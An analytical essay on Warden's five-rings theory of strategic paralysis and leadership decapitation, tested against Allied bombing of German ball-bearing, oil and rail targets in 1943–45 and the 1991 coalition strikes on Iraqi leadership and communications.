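# Leadership decapitation and Warden's five-rings theory: can a society be paralysed by striking its leaders?

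## Warden's five rings and the idea of paralysing an enemy from the top

Leadership decapitation is the strategy of killing, capturing or cutting off the leaders of a state or armed organisation to disable or change it. Brough and Williams (2011), in *Decapitation strategy*, count Sun Tzu and Machiavelli among its advocates and say it appeals because a limited operation can win a battle, turn a campaign or make a whole country fall. They also warn that success seems to depend on context. For most of history, an attacker had to get past the enemy's army to reach its ruler. Aircraft removed that obstacle, and a line of air officers came to believe that bombing could produce strategic paralysis, a condition in which an enemy still has forces but cannot direct them. John Warden, a colonel in the US Air Force, gave this belief its best-known form. He pictured any enemy as five concentric rings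 with the leaders in the middle, and he wanted air power to strike as near the middle as it could.

The word "decapitation" covers operations with different aims. Robert Pape, a political scientist whose *Bombing to Win* (1996) analysed more than thirty air campaigns, distinguishes three types. Leadership decapitation kills the ruler, in the belief that he personally drives the war. Political decapitation weakens a regime's grip so that plotters or crowds at home can overthrow it. Military decapitation cuts the national command off from its forces in the field. An attacker may also kill or nearly kill a leader to frighten him or his successor into giving way. Hyder, a US Navy officer, classes this last aim as coercion in the monograph *Decapitation Operations* (2004) and insists that decapitation means removing the head of a system, so a leader who is alive in a bunker with no working telephone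 may count as decapitated.

The aims can conflict. A frightened successor can concede only if his generals still receive and obey his orders, and plotters need to talk to one another. An attacker who hopes for a concession or a coup therefore has reason to leave intact the communications that military decapitation would destroy.

### The five rings

The image of the enemy as a body with a vulnerable brain is older than Warden. Fadok (1995), in *John Boyd and John Warden*, traces it to J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer of the First World War who wanted to win with a "shot through the head" and spare his own side a slow war of attrition. Between the wars, British and American airmen adopted the aim of paralysis but mostly targeted the economy, as in the American "industrial web" theory of bombing a few vital industries. Warden, who had read Fuller on Alexander the Great as a cadet, returned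 the focus to the ruler. His book *The Air Campaign* (1988) grew out of a thesis he had meant to write about Alexander. In it, as Fadok quotes him, he defined a centre of gravity as the point where the enemy is most vulnerable and where an attack has "the best chance of being decisive". The book gave no method for finding that point, so Warden drew up the rings late in 1988 to supply one. In August 1990 he used them to draft Instant Thunder, a plan for strikes on Iraq.

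The fullest statement of the theory is Warden's article *The Enemy as a System* (1995). He argues by analogy, taking several things that look nothing alike and finding the same five components in almost all of them.

| Ring, from the centre outwards | In a human body | In a state | In an electric grid | How many targets a state offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Brain, eyes, nerves | Government, its communications and security | Central control | One or two leaders |
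| System essentials | Food and oxygen, and the organs that convert them | Energy and money | Heat or water power in, electricity out | A few dozen |
| Infrastructure | Vessels, bones, muscles | Roads, airfields, factories | Transmission lines | Many |
| Population | Cells | People | Workers | Very many |
| Fielded forces | White blood cells | Military, police, firemen | Repairmen | Fewer than the population, but built to resist attack |

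(Warden's own name for system essentials was "organic essentials", and before that "key production".)

Warden puts leadership at the centre for two reasons. First, he argues that a machine can stand in for a heart or a lung but not for the brain, and that in a state only the command structure can take the complex decisions that keep a country on its course, or decide to abandon that course. Second, the number of targets increases from the centre out to the population, so an attacker needs far less effort to damage the inner rings. His favourite example is Muammar Gaddafi, who, he says, made concessions after a handful of bombs fell around him in 1986. He says the same bombs would have achieved nothing if dropped on Libyan tanks.

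Warden was more careful than his reputation suggests. He concedes that modern attackers can rarely reach a single leader, and he concludes that they will normally have to strike several inner rings at once. Attacks on power stations or railways put pressure on the leaders indirectly, because they must weigh the cost of rebuilding and their own chances of survival. If the leaders will not respond rationally, Warden thinks that destroying one or more outer rings can still make the state impotent. His "strategic paralysis" is therefore broader than decapitation, since it means making resistance physically impossible by any means. A country without electricity might count as paralysed even if all its ministers were alive and working.

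Each ring is also a system with five rings of its own. The heart, for example, has a control mechanism, an energy supply, vessels, cells and protective cells, and an army corps has a commander, supplies, roads, support staff and fighting troops. A planner keeps splitting each part into five until he or she reaches a target small enough to bomb. Two rounds of splitting turn the original five rings into 125 parts. In each round, the subsystem's commander or controller is the first-priority target.

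The timing of attacks matters as much as the choice of targets. Warden estimates that a state has a few hundred vital targets, with perhaps ten aiming points each. He calls hitting one or two targets a day serial war, and the enemy can respond by dispersing, moving air defences to the likely next target, counterattacking, or sending every repair crew to the same site. Parallel attack means striking many vital targets almost at once. In a hypothetical country that can repair five targets a day, damage never accumulates if the attacker hits five a day. If the attacker hits 200 in one night, repairs take forty days, and in the meantime the country lacks most of the things that repair crews themselves depend on.

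Under all this lies an equation, which Warden writes as

(Physical) × (Morale) = Outcome.

Warden's argument depends on multiplying the physical and morale terms, because a physical term close to zero then brings the outcome close to zero, whatever the morale. If the terms were added, brave soldiers could make up for lost tanks and telephones. Warden adds that an attacker should direct his effort primarily at the physical side of an enemy because it is "in theory, perfectly knowable", while human beings are unpredictable.

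The equation has no units, and nobody has measured its terms, so it is better read as an illustration of Warden's reasoning than as a law. Because it multiplies the physical term by morale, partial damage need not help. If bombing halves the physical term but the anger it causes doubles morale, the outcome is unchanged. (Warden denies that bombing stiffened morale in the Second World War, though he grants that it did not break it either.) Fadok points out that reducing the physical term to zero amounts to annihilating the enemy, which Warden himself describes as rare, difficult and usually unwise. Warden can avoid this problem by assuming that destroying a small part of the physical side, the means of command, disables the rest, but the equation cannot establish that assumption, which the rings were meant to justify.

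Fadok compares Warden with John Boyd, a fighter pilot of an older generation who also wanted to paralyse the enemy, but by disrupting his thinking. Boyd described all decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He proposed to win by going through the loop faster and more accurately than the enemy while presenting him with a mix of real threats and feints. The enemy would increasingly misread events and give orders for situations that had already passed, and his confusion would turn into panic. Warden looks for the hub, whereas Boyd would break the links between hubs and leave each of them working alone. Boyd deliberately offered no target list because he distrusted any single formula. Fadok's main doubt about Boyd is that speed matters only if the enemy also chooses to fight quickly, and Mao beat stronger opponents by dragging the war out.

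### From a hit to a political result

A decapitation strike that works by paralysis has to succeed at five things in a row. The attacker must locate the leader. The weapon must hit him, or hit the system through which he commands. Command must then actually fail. No substitute may take over in time. Finally, the attacker must get the political result for which he went to war. Put a made-up probability on each step, given that the steps before it succeeded: 0.5 for locating, 0.8 for hitting, 0.5 for command failing, 0.3 for the absence of a timely substitute and 0.5 for the political result. Then

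0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03,

or three chances in a hundred, from steps of which none looks hopeless on its own.

Better weapons hardly raise this figure. Increasing the chance of a hit from 0.8 to 1 raises the product from 3% to 3.75%. Even if the attacker always finds and hits the leader, it reaches only 7.5%, because the odds of the later steps stay the same. Doubling the chance that no substitute appears, from 0.3 to 0.6, helps more than perfect aim, raising the product to 6%. Most of the public evidence about a strike, the crater and the confirmed death, concerns whether the attacker found and hit the leader. Pape, writing after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026, judged that decapitation in nationalist conflicts often works tactically and fails strategically, as one would expect from numbers like these.

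The calculation is valid only because each probability assumes success at the earlier steps. An analyst who multiplies five separate averages from past cases is assuming that the steps are independent, and they seldom are. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of enemy (the numbers are again illustrative). The attacker's spies have thoroughly penetrated the first kind. They find the leader with probability 0.9, and because they also know his deputies and cables, the probability that command fails is 0.8 and the probability that no substitute arrives is 0.5. For the second kind, which the spies have not penetrated, the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are the same as those used above (0.5, 0.5 and 0.3), but the true chance of success across both kinds is about 7%, more than double the result of multiplying the averages.

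The dependence can also work against the attacker. A dictator's suspicion may lead him both to hide well and to keep any deputy from growing strong enough to replace him, while an elected prime minister is easy to find and replace. Swapping the two chances of locating the leader in the example lowers the answer to about 1%. Parallel attack is best understood as an attempt to make the links depend on each other in the attacker's favour, by hitting the leader, his deputies and their communications in the same hour, before anyone has moved.

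An attack can succeed without passing through all five steps. A leader who survives the bombing may still be scared into a bargain, and a successor may want peace for reasons of his own. The chain covers only success through paralysis, and Warden's own text creates a difficulty at its final step. If only the command structure can make concessions, an attacker who destroys it has removed the one party able to concede. Fadok reports Warden's answer that total paralysis frees the attacker to change the enemy's policy himself, without interference. That seems right for a limited demand, such as destroying a weapons plant. But if the demand requires people on the ground to behave differently for years, someone has to be there to govern them.

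### Is a state like a body?

A body dies without its brain, but a state that loses its leader still has deputies, ministries, provincial governors, a general staff and many other people who know roughly what their jobs are. Whether they can replace the leader quickly varies by country. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Irregular Warfare Initiative argued that power in Venezuela lay in a network of commanders, intelligence services, politicians and illicit money, so removing one man was likely to redistribute authority inside the regime. Treating the state as a body rules out this possibility without examining the state in question. Clayton Chun, in a chapter of the *U.S. Army War College Guide to National Security Issues*, edited by Bartholomees (2012), adds the case of cartels and loose revolutionary movements, whose leaders are scattered and mobile and may have no headquarters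 worth bombing.

Warden replied, in interviews with Fadok, that the rings are only a first approximation. In his view, a planner who subdivides the leadership ring far enough will discover whether one man, a bureaucracy or a quarrelling committee makes the decisions, and can choose targets accordingly. This is a fair defence of the model as a checklist, but it requires the planner to know who really decides and who would decide next. That means understanding people, and Warden had recommended physical targets precisely because people are so hard to predict.

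A related complaint is that the method assumes centres of gravity exist instead of requiring planners to find them. Warden says that all systems have an organising centre "by definition", and that no state or organisation lacks any of the five rings, because they model all systems built around living things. The method therefore cannot tell a planner when an enemy has no central leadership to strike. Fadok warns that what holds a society together may matter to the people or the army but not to the leaders, and may not be a physical object. He also thinks an enemy may have so much redundancy that it has no vulnerable centre. Warden comes close to admitting this when he writes that if a whole people fights an invader to the last, each person becomes "a strategic entity unto himself". He treats this as a special case, available only to defenders, but any enemy targeted for decapitation would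 be a defender.

Warden's historical examples do not settle whether striking a leader can paralyse an enemy. William the Conqueror won England when King Harold fell, but Harold, as Warden notes, was with his army, which lost the battle. Warden also says that Germany fought on until Hitler died, but by then Soviet troops were in the middle of Berlin, so the effect of his death cannot be separated from that of the army's defeat. He tells strategists to expect a delay between a blow at the centre and its effect at the front, comparing it to the minutes for which the earth would stay lit if the sun vanished. This advice is sensible, but without some limit on the delay, a planner whose strikes have changed nothing can always claim that the effect is still to come.

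Societies also react to attack, and Fadok cites strategy scholar Eliot Cohen's warning that analysts of this kind treat the enemy as "a passive collection of targets". Warden told Fadok that action and reaction, friction and the rest of Clausewitz's vocabulary belonged to an age of serial war and inaccurate weapons, and that a fast enough parallel attack leaves the enemy no time to respond. Fadok finds it hard to imagine a real war without friction at any speed. Chun writes that the attacker needs control of the air and a massive blow at the very start of hostilities. An attacker who builds up gradually gives the other side time to disperse and build spares. An enemy who has watched this happen to someone else can also break up his leadership before the war begins.

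In 1995, Fadok predicted that technology would lead networks of half-independent units to replace hierarchies, including those in armies. He thought cutting the vertical links between commanders and subordinates would then matter less than cutting the horizontal links between equals, which would favour Boyd's version of paralysis over Warden's.

Pape's objection rests on his finding that bombing coerces when it defeats the enemy's military strategy, usually by hurting the forces meant to carry it out, and that attacks on the economy, the people or the leaders do not coerce. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Warden replied in 1997 that Pape had undervalued decapitation and focused too much on armies in the field, when many conflicts are about more than control of territory. This is a fair point, since beating an army is a strange way to stop a government from sponsoring terrorism.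 But it only limits where Pape's finding applies, and is not evidence that striking leaders works where striking armies would not. Another critic, also in War on the Rocks, argues that by pursuing a single decisive blow, the US Air Force neglected long interdiction campaigns, which stop troops and supplies on their way to the front and have a record of winning wars.

In *Strategy and Airpower*, Warden (2011) still urged airmen to aim as directly as possible at the final strategic objective and to stop thinking in terms of battles and campaigns. David Deptula, a planner of the 1991 air campaign, developed the most useful refinement, known as effects-based operations. Under this approach, planners should ask whether a headquarters can still do its job, regardless of the building's condition. A few bombs that make the staff leave may be worth as much as many that flatten the building. This saves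 bombs and allows more simultaneous strikes, but it also requires more foresight. Chun observes that a commander must now accurately predict both what the loss of a target will do and how that will eventually influence the enemy.

Warden knew that an earlier generation of airmen had made similar promises about German industry and had not kept them. He blamed inaccurate bombing. More than half the bombs, he writes, missed by well over a thousand yards, whereas most of those dropped on Iraqi oil and electricity targets in 1991 fell within a few feet. If he is right, the German case mainly shows the effect of poor accuracy, and we can learn little from it about how well a country can repair or replace what bombs destroy.

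## Bombing German industrial bottlenecks, 1943–1945

The airmen whose record Warden was excusing had learned their ideas at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army taught its flying officers in the 1930s. Instructors there developed the industrial web theory, which holds that industries in a modern economy depend on each other's output, so an attacker who disables a few well-chosen industries can bring down the rest without bombing them. A shortage of electricity, for example, would stop factories that had never been attacked. According to From Balloons to Drones' *The Strategic Triangle*, the school also wanted air power to bend the will of the enemy's government and people, and regarded attacks on armies as inefficient. Warden later adopted many of these ideas.

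In August 1941 four former instructors, Harold George, Kenneth Walker, Haywood Hansell and Laurence Kuter, turned the theory into a plan called AWPD-1. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1*, it was a plan for defeating Germany from the air, though officially it was an aircraft production plan. The four men proposed to break the German economy by precise daylight bombing, above all of electric power, transport and oil.

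By the summer of 1943, when the Americans had enough bombers in England for large raids, target priorities had changed. The Combined Bomber Offensive, a joint programme with the British, put the German aircraft industry first and added ball bearings as a complementary target.

### Schweinfurt

Ball bearings let wheels and shafts turn with little friction, and weapons of every kind needed them, from submarines to tanks. Germany made them in very few places. About half of its output came from in and around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), which drew on searches of German factories and archives. The town had five ball-bearing factories, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids*.

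On 17 August 1943 the Americans assigned 230 B-17 bombers to Schweinfurt, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*, and a second force to the Messerschmitt aircraft works at Regensburg. By the Survey's count, 200 attacked Schweinfurt and 36 of those were lost. The damage cut the town's bearing production in September to 35% of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October again damaged the plants severely, but German fighters caught the bombers beyond the range of their escorts. Fighters and anti-aircraft guns destroyed 62 of the 228 bombers and damaged another 138. German airmen had thought that a loss of 20% would probably make the Americans stop, according to a post-war interrogation on the military history site EUCMH (2022). This loss was 27%, and the Americans stayed away from Schweinfurt for four months.

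Germany's total bearing production fell less sharply than Schweinfurt's. If Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings and its output fell to 35% of its earlier level, then national output fell to about two-thirds (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.675), assuming the other plants kept their output steady.

During the pause, the Germans appointed a commissioner with first call on labour and materials, and dispersed production to other sites. Repairs were quicker because the bombs had done much less harm to the machine tools than to the buildings. Manufacturers drew on large stocks, and designers switched to other types of bearing wherever they could. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its old level despite further raids, and the Survey's investigators found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. Willy Messerschmitt, the aircraft manufacturer, told interrogators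 that his company had never lacked bearings. But another German witness, in the interrogation on EUCMH, listed bearings, fuel and some metal parts among the shortages that held up jet aircraft.

Germany also imported bearings from the Swedish manufacturer SKF, which owned works in Schweinfurt too. Time magazine reported during the war that the bombing had left Germany relying on SKF in Sweden for more than half of its supply. Later estimates put the Swedish share at about a tenth of German needs through 1943. Swedish bearings helped Germany cope with the lost production, but it relied mostly on resources at home.

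Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, thought the Americans had abandoned a strategy that would have worked. In a signed statement of July 1945, reprinted in EUCMH, he said that destroying the bearing industry would have stopped important parts of arms production within weeks and all of it within four months. The attacks would have had to come too fast for the Germans to rebuild, and he said the delay after Schweinfurt had given Germany time to take precautions. Speer's testimony needs to be treated with care, because the economic historian Adam Tooze told Laurence Rees that Speer had stage-managed his production successes with slide shows, newsreels and statistics.

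Following Speer's advice would also have required bombers that the Americans did not have. A force that loses 27% of its aircraft on each raid and gets no replacements has only 28% of its strength left after four raids. Rapid repeat raids became practical only in early 1944, when growing numbers of P-51 fighters could escort the bombers deep into Germany.

The Allies then attacked the aircraft factories in a way closer to what Speer recommended. In the last week of February 1944, escorted bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on the factories, and within weeks the bombers had hit every known aircraft plant in Germany. The German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January. In 1944 as a whole it reportedly accepted 39,807, compared with 15,596 in 1942. John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who directed the Survey's study of overall effects, wrote long afterwards in Outlook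 India that the attacks on bearings and aircraft plants had been "sadly useless".

The raids on the aircraft industry achieved more than this suggests. American escorts, now under orders to seek out German fighters, claimed more than 1,100 of them in each of the first three months of 1944, and Germany lost experienced pilots, whom it could not replace by building more aircraft. The raids also led Germany to disperse its factories, which Messerschmitt estimated had cut the country's potential aircraft production by as much as half.

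Warden's explanation that the bombs missed fits this record poorly. Only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, but enough hit Schweinfurt to cut its output by almost two-thirds, and German arms production still carried on. The bombers also had one of their greatest successes against a plant they often attacked in bad weather, which made their aim worse there than at other targets.

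### Oil and railways

That plant was Leuna, Germany's largest synthetic oil plant. Germany had little crude oil. All its aviation fuel came from thirteen synthetic plants and three more that started up in 1944 and produced little. The Romanian and Hungarian oil fields supplied about a quarter of its total liquid fuel. The Americans began attacking the synthetic plants on 12 May 1944, and the Survey's figures show how far output fell.

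| Output of the synthetic plants, tons a month | Before the attacks | Early summer 1944 | September 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 310,000 (average) | 107,000 (June) | 17,000 |
| Aviation fuel | 175,000 (April) | 30,000 (July) | 5,000 |

The Germans worked as hard to save the oil plants as they had the bearing factories. They appointed another commissioner, who used as many as 350,000 men on repairs, dispersal and underground building. But this time the bombers came back whenever a plant was working again. They shut the Leuna plant on 12 May, and several thousand men had it partly running in about ten days. After a second raid on 28 May, it recovered to 75% of capacity by early July. It reached 53% between the raids of 7 and 20 July, and 35% before the next attacks on 28 and 29 July. More raids kept it closed until the middle of October, and by 20 November it had reached only 28%.

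Part of this decline is due to the shorter gaps between raids in July. But the first and last of these recoveries each had about five weeks (with one small raid interrupting the last), and the last brought the plant to little more than a third of the output the first had reached, so the damage was accumulating. From the first attack to the end of the war, Leuna averaged 9% of capacity. WW2DB's *Schweinfurt Ball Bearing Factories* counts 22 attacks on Schweinfurt during the war, the same number the Survey gives for Leuna. But Schweinfurt was hit only twice in the first six months, while Leuna was hit eleven times in its first five.

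From May, Germany used more fuel than it produced, and its reserves were practically gone in six months. The armies needed more fuel because they were now fighting in France as well as in the east, and retreating troops lost stocks on both fronts. In August the Soviet army took the Romanian oil fields. The air force cut pilot training, which was already short. In December the army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, counting on capturing Allied supplies, and many tank units ran out. Early in 1945 Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks massed on the Vistula without petrol. Because the fuel plants also supplied nitrogen for explosives, munitions makers ended up padding shells with rock salt.

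The heaviest attacks on German railways and canals began in September 1944. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 at the start of March 1945. Coal made up about 40% of rail traffic, and German industry depended on it. Mierzejewski (2017), in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, argues that the railway was central to Speer's whole production system, but that Allied strategists did not see this at first. Arthur Tedder, the deputy supreme commander, did not win agreement to attack the link between coal and transport until late in 1944.

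Transport mattered so much partly because every other form of substitution relied on it. A dispersed industry has to move parts between small workshops. Speer said that dispersal did not reduce production at first, and became a hindrance only after the bombers had shattered transport and communications.

Witnesses disagree about which campaign did the most damage. The Survey calls the attack on transport the decisive blow to the economy, whereas Speer ranked the attacks on the synthetic oil and chemical plants first. Galbraith later called even the bombing of transport gravely disappointing. The evidence for the oil campaign is clearer because its effects appeared within weeks and in one product at a time. The railways broke down while Germany was losing territory and the bombers were hitting nearly everything else, so nobody can say exactly how much of the final collapse the railway breakdown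 caused.

None of this persuaded Hitler to stop. In June 1944 Speer sent him several memoranda showing that Germany could not go on fighting a technical war, but he fought on for ten more months. According to the Survey, the German people would have voted to leave the war well before the end if they had been given a vote. The Survey also judged that the economic collapse would have forced the German armies to stop fighting within a few months. Allied troops overran those armies first, so the war did not show whether bombing alone would have been enough.

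### How hard is it to replace?

Mancur Olson, an economist better known for his work on collective action, drew a general lesson from these campaigns in "The Economics of Target Selection for the Combined Bomber Offensive" (1962). As a column in VoxEU explains, he thought planners had gone wrong by asking which goods were essential. In their way of thinking, production follows a fixed recipe. If a tank needs *s* tons of steel and *b* bearings, then an economy with *S* tons of steel and *B* bearings can build

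T = min(*S*/*s*, *B*/*b*)

tanks, that is, as many as the scarcer input allows. If bearings are the scarcer input, losing a third of them costs a third of the tanks, and losing all of them leaves no tanks at all. On this formula any input at all can bring down the economy, because the formula leaves out substitution.

Olson pointed out that Germany used a high proportion of its ball bearings where plain bearings would have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that industry uses 100 ball bearings a month and that only 40 go to jobs that nothing else can do. Once engineers have redesigned the rest, production can fall to 67 without reducing weapons output. Output suffers only if supply stays below 40 for long enough to exhaust the stocks. The damage therefore depends on how hard the lost supply is to replace in its most important uses, which a target list ranked by apparent importance does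 not show. Olson later used the same reasoning to explain how Britain survived the U-boats. By 1942 its food imports had fallen to about half their rate in the first months of the war, yet people were eating about as many calories as before.

He did not conclude that economic warfare is useless. Substitution works best when an economy is rich enough to have many trivial uses to give up, and when the attacker cuts off only part of the supply. Germany lost nearly all of its aviation fuel production. Output in September 1944 was 3% of output in April, and an air force could not make up that loss by cutting waste. Synthetic oil was already a substitute for the crude that Germany lacked, and the large, complex plants that made it were hard to break up and disperse.

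Replaceability explains only part of the difference between bearings and oil, because the Allies also bombed oil much more heavily. They dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on the bearings industry in the whole war and 18,328 tons on Leuna alone. Speer may therefore have been partly right about bearings. A sustained campaign on that scale could perhaps have pushed supply below the essential minimum, although it would have had to outlast the stocks, the redesign and the repairs.

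The planners made the opposite mistake with electricity, leaving it alone partly because they believed that Germany's grid could switch power between regions to cover any loss. The Survey found that the grid had been precarious since the start of the war, and that German officials had worried about the Allies finding out. Germany also couldn't stockpile electricity as it could bearings. Speer reported an official estimate that losing 60% of power production would have brought down the whole network. That would have been a large task, since destroying the 95 biggest stations would have removed only a little over half of Germany's capacity, but the Survey judged that much smaller losses would have hurt war production. AWPD-1 had put electric power among its main targets in 1941, but the bombers never tested whether that was the right choice.

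Olson's question also applies to leaders, whose replacement depends on deputies and advance plans. In 1945 Speer was asked how much the loss of records in the raids had hurt production and administration. He answered that it had temporarily loosened the bonds of bureaucracy, and that he often received messages that an administration building had burnt out and production was continuing at full pressure.

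## Strikes on Iraq's leadership and communications in 1991

Warden had blamed the disappointing results of bombing Germany on inaccurate bombs. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 gave him a chance to try the approach with accurate ones. He ran a planning directorate in the Pentagon that included Checkmate, a small group of Air Force officers who studied how to fight particular wars. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told his staff that they knew how to defeat Iraq, and that they would write the plan first and work out later how to win support for it. He then told his superiors about the plan when he had little to show them. His haste helped, because General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the region, was busy moving troops to Saudi Arabia and had no offensive plan of his own.

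Warden's staff named the plan Instant Thunder, in contrast to Rolling Thunder, the gradual bombing of North Vietnam in the 1960s. They proposed to hit 84 targets in about six days, working from the leadership outwards. They expected the strikes to paralyse Saddam Hussein's government and perhaps bring it down, so that Iraq would leave Kuwait without a land battle. They planned a parallel attack on the whole country and gave very little attention to the Iraqi army.

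Warden briefed Schwarzkopf on 17 August and Charles Horner, the general in charge of Schwarzkopf's air forces, on 20 August. Schwarzkopf liked the plan, but Horner disliked it because Iraqi divisions on the Saudi border could have driven south while his bombers were over Baghdad. Horner sent Warden home but kept Warden's assistant, Deptula, and put Brigadier General Buster Glosson in charge of the planning. Glosson's group, nicknamed the Black Hole, turned Instant Thunder into the first phase of a longer campaign, which continued with attacks on the Iraqi army and ended with a ground offensive.

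The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume I* (1993) found that the planners had worked out the first 48 hours in extraordinary detail but had done surprisingly little on the last two phases, which it took as a sign that they still believed air power could win alone. It also found that they had kept intelligence analysts out of much of the work. Those involved disagree about how much credit Warden deserves. The writer of the foreword to Reynolds's *Heart of the Storm*, a history of the planning, sent the manuscript to many of the participants, and most of them complained of inaccuracies and a bias in Warden's favour.

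### The attacks and what survived them

After the war the Air Force commissioned an inquiry led by Eliot Cohen. His team could count the attacks in detail, but it had no Iraqi records, so it knew much less about their effects than the investigators who had searched German factories in 1945.

The American-led coalition made nearly 850 strikes on Iraq's leadership and communications, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume II* (1993). The survey counted a strike each time an aircraft or missile attacked a separate aiming point, so one flight could make several. These strikes were about 2% of the roughly 40,000 made on surface targets in the whole war. Adding electricity, oil, railways, weapons plants and the other targets that the planners called strategic raises the share to about 15%. Most of the remaining strikes were against the Iraqi army.

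| | Leadership | Communications |
|---|---|---|
| Typical targets | Residences, ministries, command bunkers, secret police headquarters | Telephone exchanges, microwave relays, radio and television stations, cables |
| Targets listed at the start of the war | 33 | 56 |
| Targets listed at the end | 44 | 146 |
| Share of the strikes | About a third | About two-thirds |

The 2% figure understates the effort, because the planners used their best weapons on these targets. About 480 of the strikes used precision weapons. F-117 stealth aircraft carried out about four-fifths of those, and cruise missiles made up most of the rest. The heaviest attacks came in the first two nights, before the coalition had won control of the air.

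Western firms had built much of Iraq's telephone network, so the planners knew which floors of the exchanges to aim at. F-117s hit the Al Karakh exchange in Baghdad, perhaps the most important in the country, on the first and fifth days. They destroyed its microwave tower and a quarter of the top two floors, which held the switching equipment. But by the end of the second week, planners and analysts could see that the national network had not collapsed.

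The Iraqis had several ways to send the same message. Coaxial cables followed the Tigris and Euphrates from Baghdad to Basra in the south, with microwave relays beside them as a backup. Fibre-optic lines followed an oil pipeline to Basra and on towards Kuwait, and operators could connect them to the coaxial network. Bomb damage to the fibre-optic stations was misleading because a bomb could flatten the building without breaking the underground junction box, which only a precise or lucky hit would do.

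As an invented example, suppose messages can travel by three independent routes, and the bombers have each one cut on any given day with probability 0.8. All three are then cut on only 0.8³ = 51% of days. If each day is also independent, the chance of blocking every message for three days running is 0.51³, or about 13%. A government can order a retreat during a single gap in the disruption, although it needs its lines open all the time to direct a fast-moving battle.

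The planners hoped that broken cables would force the Iraqis to use radio, which the coalition could jam or listen to. Iraqi commanders followed their security rules and stayed off the radio until the ground war. Couriers also carried orders, and ministers and staffs moved out of buildings they expected the coalition to bomb. According to the U.S. Air Force's survey team, key parts of the regime probably moved at least once. The team added that cutting Iraqi communications completely would not necessarily have suited the coalition, which wanted to intercept Iraqi signals.

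When bombing the central exchanges failed to bring down the network, the planners looked beyond them. They attacked cable vaults under the relay towers along the pipeline. In the second week of February, F-117s brought down spans of two bridges in central Baghdad because the planners believed fibre-optic cables under the roadways linked the leadership to its missile units. The list of communications targets grew partly because the planners added army headquarters before the ground offensive, but much of the growth came from this search for the last working links. On the eve of the offensive, American intelligence still rated some 45 leadership and communications targets as operational.

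### The Al Firdos bunker

The attack on the Al Firdos bunker changed how freely the planners could choose targets in Baghdad. Al Firdos was one of ten bunkers in the city's suburbs that analysts regarded as secondary command posts. It had two levels, one underground, and could shelter about 1,400 people. The planners ignored it for three weeks because they thought nobody was using it. In early February American intelligence reported that it might now be in use as a command post. In the early hours of 13 February two F-117s each dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on the same point of its roof.

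Families were sleeping on the bunker's upper level. Iraqi sources later put the dead at 200 to 300 civilians, more than 100 of them children. Air Force Magazine gives a range of 200 to 400, and Iraqi officials spoke of 500 at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *THE WEEK IN THE GULF*. In his *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Allied Bombing in Baghdad* (1991), White House spokesman Marlin Fitzwater called the deaths tragic but insisted that the bunker was a military command centre. American officials also suggested that Saddam had let civilians in to shield it, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, February 13, 1991*, a chronology drawn from the press. Cohen's team found no sign that the planners had known about the families. The building could have been both a command post and a shelter, since it had two floors.

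Television stations around the world showed pictures of the bodies that morning. From the same day, Schwarzkopf reviewed every target in central Baghdad himself. Strikes on leadership targets fell sharply for a week, and planners did not resume trying to finish the target list until the last week of the war. Air force intelligence officers proposed bombing three more Baghdad bridges to cut cables, but the coalition did not bomb them. The U.S. Air Force's researchers considered these limits modest compared with those of the Vietnam War. They also found no written order from Washington and thought officials had probably passed the guidance by secure telephone.

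The bombers hit Al Firdos with unusual accuracy, but the planners did not know who was inside. Better intelligence about people would have helped more that night than a better bomb, but Warden had tried to develop a theory that did not depend on such intelligence.

### Killed, cut off or overthrown

The strikes served three aims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Killing Saddam was the least openly stated. In September 1990 Glosson's planners proposed the "decapitation" of the regime to change the government. By the time they briefed President George H. W. Bush in October, they had replaced it with two narrower aims, destroying the regime's means of command and disrupting its contact with the Iraqi people. Glosson recalled that Bush had ruled out Saddam's removal as an objective. The planners also saw that a campaign would very probably fail if its declared purpose was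 to kill one man. But Robert Gates, then a senior White House official, later said that the White House had hoped Saddam "would be killed in a bunker", according to the Los Angeles Times (2003).

Saddam was believed to move constantly even before the war, seldom sleeping more than a few nights in one place. On the first night the coalition attacked only his more likely locations, usually with one precision weapon each. It tried again when it had a lead, and late in February it sent four aircraft against bunkers and a type of motor home that he might have been using as a mobile headquarters. These attempts failed because the coalition could not locate him, so the 1991 war provides no evidence about what effect his death would have had.

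Much more evidence exists on whether the strikes cut Saddam off from his army. On 29 January, almost two weeks into the bombing, Iraqi troops crossed the Saudi border and seized the town of Khafji, but coalition aircraft and Arab ground troops defeated them within days. Saddam had travelled to Basra to give his commanders their orders in person, so the attack shows that he could still start a large operation but was relying on slow communication. Iraq also kept firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia until 25 February. This is weaker evidence of his control than it looks, since missile crews with pre-delegated authority (advance permission to act without further orders) could have kept firing after losing contact with Baghdad.

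The withdrawal from Kuwait is stronger evidence that Saddam could still communicate with his forces. On 25 February, after nearly six weeks of attacks on his communications and with the ground war under way, he apparently managed to send them a general order to retreat. He could not have given this order weeks earlier, because it had to arrive at a particular moment. Saddam could also still reach the public. Bob Simon, an American television reporter held prisoner by the Iraqis, heard his guards listening to Saddam's speeches on the radio after Khafji, at the start of the ground war and at the ceasefire.

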